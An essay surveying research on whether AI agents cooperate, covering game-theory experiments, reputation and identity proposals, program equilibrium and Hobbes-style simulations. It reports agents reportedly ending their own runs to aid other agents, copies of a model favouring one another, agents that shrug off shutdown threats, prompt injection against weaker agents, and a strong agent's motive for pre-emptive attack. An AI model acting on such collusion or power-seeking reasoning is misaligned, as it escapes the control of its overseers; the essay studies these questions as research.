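Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their agents' choices fit a rule based on what they expected their partners to do better than one based on past rewards. Suppose an agent has chosen P in five meetings, while its partners chose P twice and J three times. The agent has earned an average of 10 points a meeting from P and has never tried J, so a rule based on rewards favours P. A rule based on expectations favours J, because the next partner will probably choose J.

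But an agent that merely copied the most common letter in its memory would also choose J. To tell expectation from imitation, an experimenter could reward agents for choosing different letters from each other. An agent that expected the other to choose J would then avoid it, while an imitator would still choose it.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, raise the same problem for norms. Agents may act alike because they share expectations, because it benefits them, or because they copy one another. To measure expectations, they had groups of four agents decide how much to put into a common fund. After each round, every agent privately reported what contribution it considered typical and what it considered acceptable. Over 20 rounds the reports became more alike, especially about what was typical. Agents also tended to move their next contribution about a fifth of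 the way towards the amount they had called acceptable. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, though it often gave no answer about what was acceptable.

These reports are better evidence of a norm than matching behaviour alone, but the agents saw their own earlier answers in later prompts. Asking for the reports raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10. An agent that has written that 7 tokens is acceptable may contribute 7 just because the number is in its prompt. A stronger test would change what an agent reads about the other agents' expectations while keeping those agents' behaviour the same.

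Groups of AI agents can settle on a shared choice without a leader when no agent gains by deviating. In the naming game, an agent that abandons the group's letter loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. Hume's farmer, however, gains by breaking his word once his neighbour has helped him. Experiments with interchangeable letters can't show what an AI agent would do in his place.

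## Do AI agents keep cooperating when defection pays?

A prisoner's dilemma puts an AI agent in the place of Hume's farmer. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models on this game and three others with a similar temptation, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The games were:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
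- A traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. At any shared price above 2, either seller gains by going one lower.
- A trust game, in which one agent decides how much to invest with another, and the other decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.
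- A public goods game, in which three agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a fund that then returns ½ to every member.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before it answers. When they played each game once, with nothing added, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80 per cent of the time.

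### Giving agents a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. With repetition, the same agents play each other again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. With reputation, agents change partners every round but see what each new partner did recently. A fuller version of reputation also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done.

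With mediation, an agent can let a program choose its action, and every agent knows the program's rules in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent then never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the other agent delegates too.

In a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Each agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

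The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that an agent gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. These payoffs aren't rates of cooperation. An agent that cooperates with defectors can score below 0, and one that receives payments under a contract can score above 1.

| Mechanism | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
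|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

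Contracts worked best on average, and for every model except Claude and GPT-4o. Claude did better with mediation, because under contracts it was sometimes too generous to agents that defected. Its contract score is also very uncertain, since each combination of models played only three times. GPT-4o did best with repetition. It often failed to delegate to a mediator, and sometimes picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable" even after working out which action was best.

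The two most effective mechanisms, contracts and mediation, both make promises binding. The game's software carries out the contract payments, and a mediator can't depart from its published plan. Hobbes wanted a sovereign for the same purpose, but this software binds only agents that choose to sign a contract or delegate to a mediator. Repetition and reputation, which don't make promises binding, worked less well.

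Reputation did worst, and the agents' choices suggest that this was because a good record brought agents little benefit. Agents usually defected against partners that had just defected, as indirect reciprocity requires, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In theory, the fuller record should have helped agents tell a justified refusal to cooperate from an unjustified one, but payoffs were lower with it.

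The agents also responded oddly to the prospect of future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition worked about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three cases, since with these payoffs the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain it once the chance reaches 50 per cent. But people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data cooperated more as that chance rose. With reputation, the agents did slightly better when future rounds mattered less, the opposite of what would be expected.

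Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. They couldn't do the calculation for reputation. Repetition can therefore work almost as well as contracts once users have dropped the lower-earning models. The calculation reuses payoffs from matches already played, so it assumes the remaining models would keep behaving in the same way.

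Models sometimes failed to coordinate even when they had no incentive to defect. In a stag hunt, where neither side gains by exploiting the other, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. Older models had a similar weakness. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Elif Akata and colleagues, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, in which a capable model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but badly in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game with the same structure as the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's. A model can therefore be good at looking after its own score but bad at settling on a shared plan.

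### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

An earlier experiment suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven agents running on the same model through 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. Each agent then chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally.

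Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gave its target 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents saw what everyone had done but couldn't identify one another across rounds, because their labels changed every round. The instructions didn't specify a goal.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
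|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The top four are conventional models, and the others are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. In the 2006 experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens in total. Those losses probably explain why o3-mini at its high setting contributed a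 fair amount and still earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that everyone would get by contributing nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain the free-riding by the reasons the agents gave, which they had GPT-4o sort into categories. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed appealed more often to equilibrium strategy and the gains from free-riding. One o1-mini agent reasoned that it would earn most by contributing nothing, since nothing in the group without sanctions enforced cooperation. Agents in the groups that grew more cooperative talked more about the benefit to everyone. The researchers conclude that reasoning pushes models towards choices that are individually rational but collectively harmful.

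The researchers' own figures give some reason to doubt that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Contributions from o3-mini rose as its reasoning setting went from low to high, although the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting and one of o1-preview. Conventional and reasoning models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their cooperation.

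Other experiments compare a model with itself. Bin Tareaf (2026) found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that asking the small model Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. So reasoning can make a model defect. But in *CoopEval*, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash both defected without a mechanism and both did well with contracts.

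*CoopEval* is also the better guide to newer models, which defected in its one-off games with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this may be because developers now train even conventional models on text written by reasoning models. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or less in the game with a choice of groups, but it usually contributed nothing in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. The second game had only one round and no rewards, and agents had instructions to maximise their own points.

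### Gossip instead of a judge

Reasoning may also make models more responsive to incentives, so that they cooperate or defect depending on which benefits them more. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their agents took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could give up some of its points so that the recipient gained more than the donor lost, but no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour.

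In one version, only the two agents involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, in its own words and in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Later partners could read everything posted about an agent before deciding whether to help it. No central judge decided who was in good standing, and recipients were free to lie.

Zhu and colleagues show that with gossip and no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents give the future enough weight. The threshold is the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain, the same ratio that appears in the condition for indirect reciprocity. These are the percentages of choices in which donors gave:

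| | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional models** | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

The reasoning models never gave without gossip but mostly gave with it. When Zhu and colleagues told agents how many rounds there would be, which makes defection the only equilibrium, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some conventional models kept giving. Reasoning models also gave more when future payoffs counted for more. These results are consistent with the view that reasoning models follow incentives, and hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning simply makes them selfish. The averages for Kimi-K2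 and Qwen3-235B are rough because each comes from five runs that varied a lot.

The system coped with some dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted anything, and the others gave to it less and less as complaints spread. They also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still finished with more points than the liars, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

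Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could post only a 1 or a 0 instead of a full message, and nobody had told them which meant good. Even after everyone knew the code, some models still did worse than with full messages. Agents evidently need a shared convention about what praise means before reputation can sustain cooperation. That may be one reason gossip succeeded where *CoopEval*'s bare records of past moves did poorly. Another may be that *CoopEval* mixed different models, whereas each of Zhu and colleagues' main groups apparently ran on a single one.

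The experimenters also gave gossip favourable conditions. Every message reached everyone, and no agent could shed a bad reputation. Some prompts also explained the game's equilibria, though Zhu and colleagues found this helped only some of the weaker models. They warn that a real system of this kind could exclude someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Punishment that didn't help

Peer punishment requires the punisher to give something up, unlike refusing to help a cheat. Teo repeated Herrmann and colleagues' experiment with AI agents instead of students. Teo kept the same rules, giving each agent 20 tokens a round, and ran the game both with and without the option to punish.

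The agents ran on six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but it slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. For example, contributions fell from 15.6 to 13.6 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.0 to 7.5 with the largest.

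Three of the mid-sized models tended to punish whoever had contributed most. Some students did this too, apparently in revenge, but the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to the punishment they had just received. Two of the models punished high contributors even in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, as most people do, but contributions still didn't rise. Calling the penalty a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points in the prompt made no consistent difference.

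Teo warns that the agents' choice of whom to punish changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, so that result needs replication. The software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents punished at least as much as reported. The paper is a working draft and covers one family of models.

The comparison is also difficult because people and agents behaved differently without punishment. People's contributions fell over time as they tired of supporting free-riders, and by the last round they had little left to lose. The agents' contributions stayed level or rose, ending between 8 and 16 tokens. There was therefore less free-riding for punishment to correct among the agents, but that would explain a small benefit better than a loss.

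Bin Tareaf ran a similar test on other freely available models. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by more than half of what an agent could give. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished. Both experiments show that being able to punish isn't enough to make a group more cooperative, because the targets also have to respond by contributing more. Both used fairly small models, so stronger ones might not fail in the same way.

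### Famous games, fragile prompts and groups of copies

Barrie and Törnberg worry that models playing the naming game recall a known result, and the same worry applies to these games. Bin Tareaf tested for this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player refuses, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused received 40 points, which makes it sensible to turn down anything lower.

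Only one of the twelve models he tested moved its threshold to 40, and it was the only reasoning model. Qwen3-32B began refusing offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it had recalled the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

Recall can't explain everything, however. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the direction of the results in 30 classic social experiments, then had groups of agents act out the same experiments. The best score for getting the direction right was 0.85 for prediction but only 0.45 for simulation. Models often predict the famous result correctly but fail to reproduce it. Similarly, Teo's agents didn't reproduce the well-known rise in contributions under punishment.

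Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. Two other models stopped cooperating altogether when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. With the prompt unchanged, none of the twelve models had an average cooperation rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. Their averages ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a single figure for AI agents in general would mean very little.

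Points are also worth nothing to an agent after the game, whereas students who choose badly go home with less money. Telling agents to maximise points partly makes up for this. The results then show how agents pursue a goal somebody has given them, as they do when bargaining for an owner. They are weaker evidence about agents whose instructions mention no goal or several goals.

Most of the groups were small, with two to seven members, and outside *CoopEval* they were usually copies of one model. Copies tend to behave alike, so a group of them may cooperate fully or not at all. Human groups usually include some people who free-ride, some who cooperate if others do, and a few who punish, and this mixture creates the interesting problems of enforcement.

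The most reliable findings come from comparing how the same model behaves under different rules. A quirk in how a model reads a prompt could affect its cooperation in both versions of a game, but it is unlikely to explain why so many different models switched from defecting to cooperating when gossip or contracts made cooperation worthwhile. Capable agents with a selfish goal can therefore cooperate if the rules reward it, but good behaviour in one setting is poor evidence that they will cooperate in another where cheating pays. The evidence is stronger for binding agreements than for decentralised enforcement, because contracts worked in groups of different models, while gossip worked best in groups of copies of the same model.

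## Which conditions of human cooperation do AI agents lack?

In the gossip experiments, every agent kept its name, so a bad reputation stayed with the agent that had earned it. Outside the laboratory, an owner can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start another in seconds. Among people, reputation, boycotts and repeated dealing all depend on the fact that each person has one body, cares about their own future, and is vulnerable to their neighbours. Nobody has to arrange these conditions for people. AI agents may lack all of them, though they also have some advantages that people don't.

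### Lasting identity

Anyone who wants to punish a cheat later has to recognise the cheat. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the internet, where a new name may take only a few keystrokes. They describe a woman who joined an online support group with false stories about an eating disorder. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another.

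The standard prisoner's dilemma shows how much a new name must cost to deter defection. Suppose that traders cooperate with everyone except known defectors. A trader who defects gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round she takes a new name at a cost of *k*, and everyone cooperates with her again. When she defects, she discounts that later cost to δ*k*, where δ is her discount factor. The cost deters her only if δ*k* is at least 2.

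With a discount factor of 0.9, a new name has to cost at least 2.22 to deter a player from defecting. If new names are free, nothing deters her, however patient she is. If she couldn't change her name, she would lose 18 to permanent retaliation.

If members can easily change names, a group can compensate by trusting newcomers less. In Friedman and Resnick's version, newcomers cooperate with established members, who defect against them. With the standard payoffs, a newcomer then gets 0 instead of 3 in the first round. A cheat who returns under a new name gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the next round. Cheating brings no net gain if 3δ is at least 2, so the discount factor δ must be at least two thirds. This calculation ignores what established members gain from newcomers. If δ is 0.9, established members need to defect against only about three newcomers in four.

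These dues fall on honest newcomers too, but Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where members sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than dues do. For example, if the group welcomed newcomers until an established member misbehaved, newcomers would nearly always be under suspicion, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. With dues, the average member in their model loses about half a point over a lifetime, where each round of mutual cooperation is worth one point, so somebody who stays ten rounds loses only about 5 per cent. The loss would be greater for AI agents that a company starts for one job and then deletes, because they are always newcomers.

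An entry fee would let members trust newcomers, but a single fee doesn't suit both rich and poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich members care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. Under the example's payoffs, the fee has to be about 111 to deter the rich from cheating, while a poor member gains only about 10 in total by taking part. Large companies and hobbyists who run AI agents could differ as much in how much they care about money.

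Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one name per community and can't see which name the person chose. This works only if applicants can first prove who they are, and an AI agent has no legal identity to prove.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes linking each agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. An intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only after something goes wrong. Each running agent could also have its own ID, with certificates showing, for example, which tools it can use. If an agent splits a harmful job among sub-agents, investigators could use their IDs to trace the job back to the original agent.

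Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

An owner could also earn a good record with a careful agent and then run a reckless one under the same ID. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would prevent this with a cryptographic proof that ties the operator to the exact program that ran. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also includes the agent's past behaviour and what its owner has authorised, such as trades of up to $50,000 within a set period. Both are still proposals. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating work to an agent, and no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

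It also isn't clear what an agent's record of past behavior should be attached to. If it is attached to one exact program, every software update leaves the agent with no record. Attaching it to the owner lets it survive updates but makes it a weaker guide to how the current program will behave.

### A stake in the future

The threat of exclusion deters a person who would otherwise be around to benefit from future trade. An agent whose owner resets it after each task will neither remember a penalty nor suffer from it. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may not have a single future self, because its owner can copy it. It also may not care about the reputation of its successors.

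Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, but the agent values its continuation's payoffs only half as much as its own. Its discount factor is then 0.45, which is just too low for the threat of permanent retaliation to deter it from defecting. An agent that places no value on its continuation's payoffs will ignore every future penalty.

Perrault and Wilder put models in a simulated workplace to find out why they cooperate. Each agent earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for upkeep. It shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The agent chooses between packages of work, and its choice also determines what another model earns. In one case the agent has 9 credits, not enough for the next payment, while the other model has 20. Different models cooperated for different reasons, and small changes in how the prompt described the agent's role could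 change their behaviour dramatically.

The threat of shutdown may not reliably deter AI agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Perrault and Wilder caution that this doesn't show that the agents cared about one another, since they may have helped for instrumental reasons. Whatever the reason, an agent that will end its own run to help others is hard to deter with the threat of shutdown.

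The owner usually does have future trade to lose. Suppose an owner runs 100 agents and one of them cheats for a gain of 2. If traders boycott only that agent, the owner stands to lose future trade worth 18, and may avoid even that loss by starting a replacement. If they boycott all 100, the owner loses 1,800. Collective responsibility gave California's prison gangs a reason to vet new members, and it would give owners a reason to test their agents.

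But a permanent boycott would be too harsh. If each of the owner's 100 agents defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, one of them will defect about every ten rounds. Smaller penalties that rise with repetition, like those Ostrom found in lasting commons, would suit such an owner better. Penalizing the owner works only if others can identify the owner and the owner has something to lose. The penalty affects the agent only through how the owner responds. An owner can supervise an agent more closely after a fine but can't always foresee what it will do.

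### Rough equality

Hobbes's argument begins with the claim that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. If one AI agent became so capable that all the others together couldn't harm it, it would have no reason to attack out of fear and nothing to gain from a pact of mutual restraint. The others would have no hope of stopping it by attacking first. Hobbes's war of all against all would no longer follow, but there would be no peace between equals either, because the strong agent could take what it wanted.

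Hobbes held that irresistible power carries a natural right to rule, though he attributed such power only to God. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would not be bound by justice toward them.

Mutual deterrence fails long before one agent is invincible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every later round if the victim stops cooperating. A very capable agent may lose only 0.1 a round, because it can do most of the victim's work itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, those future losses total 0.9, less than the 2 it gains by cheating. Three such partners could deter it by all leaving when it cheats one of them, since it would then lose 2.7. Weaker agents therefore depend more than equals do on boycotts, and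 on being able to organise them.

The stronger agent may also be able to trick the weaker one. Chan and colleagues suggest that weak agents may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Users might therefore want agents' capabilities to be certified, so that they can let their own agents deal only with agents that are no stronger. But if everyone followed this rule, only equally strong agents would deal with each other.

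Expected inequality may be even more dangerous than existing inequality. If a rival will be unbeatable next month, an agent that fears it has good reason to attack before then. Hobbes called this kind of pre-emptive attack "anticipation."

### Reading a partner's program

AI agents may have an advantage over people when it comes to assurance. People have to guess at one another's intentions, but a program can read another program before deciding what to do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this can produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, with no reputation or later punishment. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and both submit this one:

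*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. He also proves that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the payoff the others can't prevent it from getting. Unfair bargains can therefore be equilibria, as in repeated games, and so can mutual defection.

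Requiring an exact match is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one player could end cooperation by adding a comment to the code, even though comments don't affect what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that cooperate if they can prove mathematically that their partner will cooperate with them, and otherwise defect.

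Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Consider the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof, and both programs find it. (They have to be able to search through long enough proofs.)

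*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler design. The program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two copies of the program meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate. Each level above then copies that move and cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

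These designs don't carry over directly to neural networks, the kind of system behind language models. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which companies often keep secret. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) adds that one network would have to process another at least as large as itself as input, whereas modern models are usually far larger than their inputs. Matching weights wouldn't be enough either, because two copies of a model can behave differently if their owners give them different instructions. Researchers also can't yet prove much about what a large network will do.

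A language model can avoid some of these problems by writing a short program to act for it. Auditors can inspect and test this code, unlike a network's weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can understand such programs. The best model, o4-mini, correctly predicted 88 per cent of the time whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

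The partner also needs to know that the published program is the one that actually ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted computers that issue a cryptographic certificate confirming this. But the guarantee covers only what the short program controls, so the model that wrote it could still cheat in other ways.

Agents may be able to cooperate with much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, they see only a noisy measure of how different their policies are. Each agent cooperates if this number is below a threshold its owner chose. In one example, an agent always gains 1 by defecting, and gains 3 if its partner cooperates. The noise is a random amount between 0 and 1, so if both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

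An owner who lowers the threshold to 0.9 also makes the two policies differ by 0.1. His agent now defects 20 per cent of the time, which gains him 0.2. But his partner's agent also detects the difference and defects 10 per cent of the time, which loses him 0.3. So neither owner gains from a small move towards defection.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that started with eight kinds of program and varied how much the programs knew about one another. Cooperation generally rose as the programs knew more, except in a few narrow ranges where they knew very little. The result depends on which programs are available, so it doesn't predict how real agents will behave.

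### When copies choose alike

Copies of one model may cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. Suppose your partner in the standard prisoner's dilemma will choose as you do with probability *s*. Your expected payoff is 3*s* if you cooperate and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if you defect, so cooperation looks better when *s* is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument for cooperating. Evidential decision theory supports it, because your choice is evidence of what your partner will do. It fails under causal decision theory, because your choice doesn't cause your partner's, and defecting gives you a better outcome whatever your partner does.

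In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models cooperated when told how similar they were to their partners. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at higher levels of similarity.

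This cooperation would be easy to exploit. Gemini and Claude responded even to random similarity scores, so a defector could just claim to be similar. When models judged similarity by reading a partner's reasoning, they tended to rate it as very similar to their own. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

Similarity between agents helps most in pure coordination. Two copies of an agent that have to choose a meeting place will probably think of the same one. Similarity is less useful in a hawk–dove contest, where both copies may fight unless something distinguishes them, such as which one already holds the contested resource.

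Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose that three agents check a deal and each misses one fraud in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same fraud only once in a thousand times, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, it could be once in ten. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped, since Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that these make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks. Decentralised enforcement relies on somebody noticing the breach, so it may fail in a population of near-copies that all miss the same things.

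### Training agents to cooperate

Hobbes thought that people who take pride in keeping their promises were too rare to rely on. AI developers can try to make this trait common in their agents.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports a small-scale experiment in which networks that started out random took turns learning the best reply to each other and generally ended up defecting. Other networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. When these networks then learned to pursue their own payoffs against each other, they still cooperated part of the time.

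Good behaviour doesn't reveal whether an agent cooperates with a copy of itself because it cares about the group or only because the two have the same goals. Perrault and Wilder suggest testing this by putting the agent's rewards in conflict with its copy's. The agent should keep cooperating if it cares about the group and stop otherwise.

Owners won't want their agents to be generous to everyone, however. As Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note, an agent with access to your bank account shouldn't give your money away, and one that negotiates for you shouldn't split the difference if it can get a better deal. An agent that bargains hard but keeps its agreements would be more useful. It would also have to behave this way when following its owner's instructions, and most of the models in *CoopEval* defected in one-off games when told to maximise their own points.

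Even if most developers succeeded, a few who didn't try could undo much of the benefit, as a few dominators can in Hobbes's state of nature. Well-trained agents would still need a reliable way to recognise one another.

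## Do groups of AI agents need a ruler?

Hobbes would say that agents that can't tell whom to trust need a ruler strong enough to make them all keep their agreements. Researchers have tested this idea in simulations, some modelled directly on *Leviathan*. Other studies have given agents a constitution, an elected manager or a platform that can remove them. Most of these groups became more orderly, though in several cases the experimenters' rules made any other result unlikely.

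### Simulating *Leviathan*

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), which predates agents built on language models, placed four learning programs on a grid of 16 squares. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well every move has worked in each situation. An agent earned a point a turn for every square it held. It could also invade another agent's square, which gained it 10 points and lost the victim 25. If every agent invaded once and was invaded once, each would lose 15 points overall, but in the short run each still gained by invading. Ordinary Q-learners never settled into peace.

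Long then added three mechanisms based on Hobbes. Whenever one agent learned from a move, the others updated their tables as if they had made the move themselves. After each round of moves, the agents voted on whether to defer to a sovereign. If at least three of the four voted for it, all of them had to stay on their own land and farm until the next vote. Every agent received a bonus if the vote passed, and those who had voted for the sovereign lost 10 points each if it failed. In three runs of 250,000 moves, the agents learned to vote for the sovereign and invasions fell to zero.

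Peace is expected after a successful vote, because nobody can then invade. The agents learned to choose the sovereign, and they received a bonus for doing so. The ordinary learners could also vote and collect the bonus, but their learning rule ignored the bonus. Long didn't test the mechanisms separately, so shared learning may explain much of the result. The sovereign is a rule of the game, not an agent, and needs no soldiers, so the game doesn't test the coordination that a human ruler's power depends on.

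In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the ruler was one of the agents. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, each began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate one unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, donate or rob. An agent that was robbed could concede or fight back, and the stronger agent had better odds of winning. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and could not refuse it anything. In return, the robber owed it protection. If the robber later conceded to another agent, its subordinates also came under that agent.

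All four of the basic runs ended with everybody under one ruler. These are the averages across 85 runs, most of which varied some setting:

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

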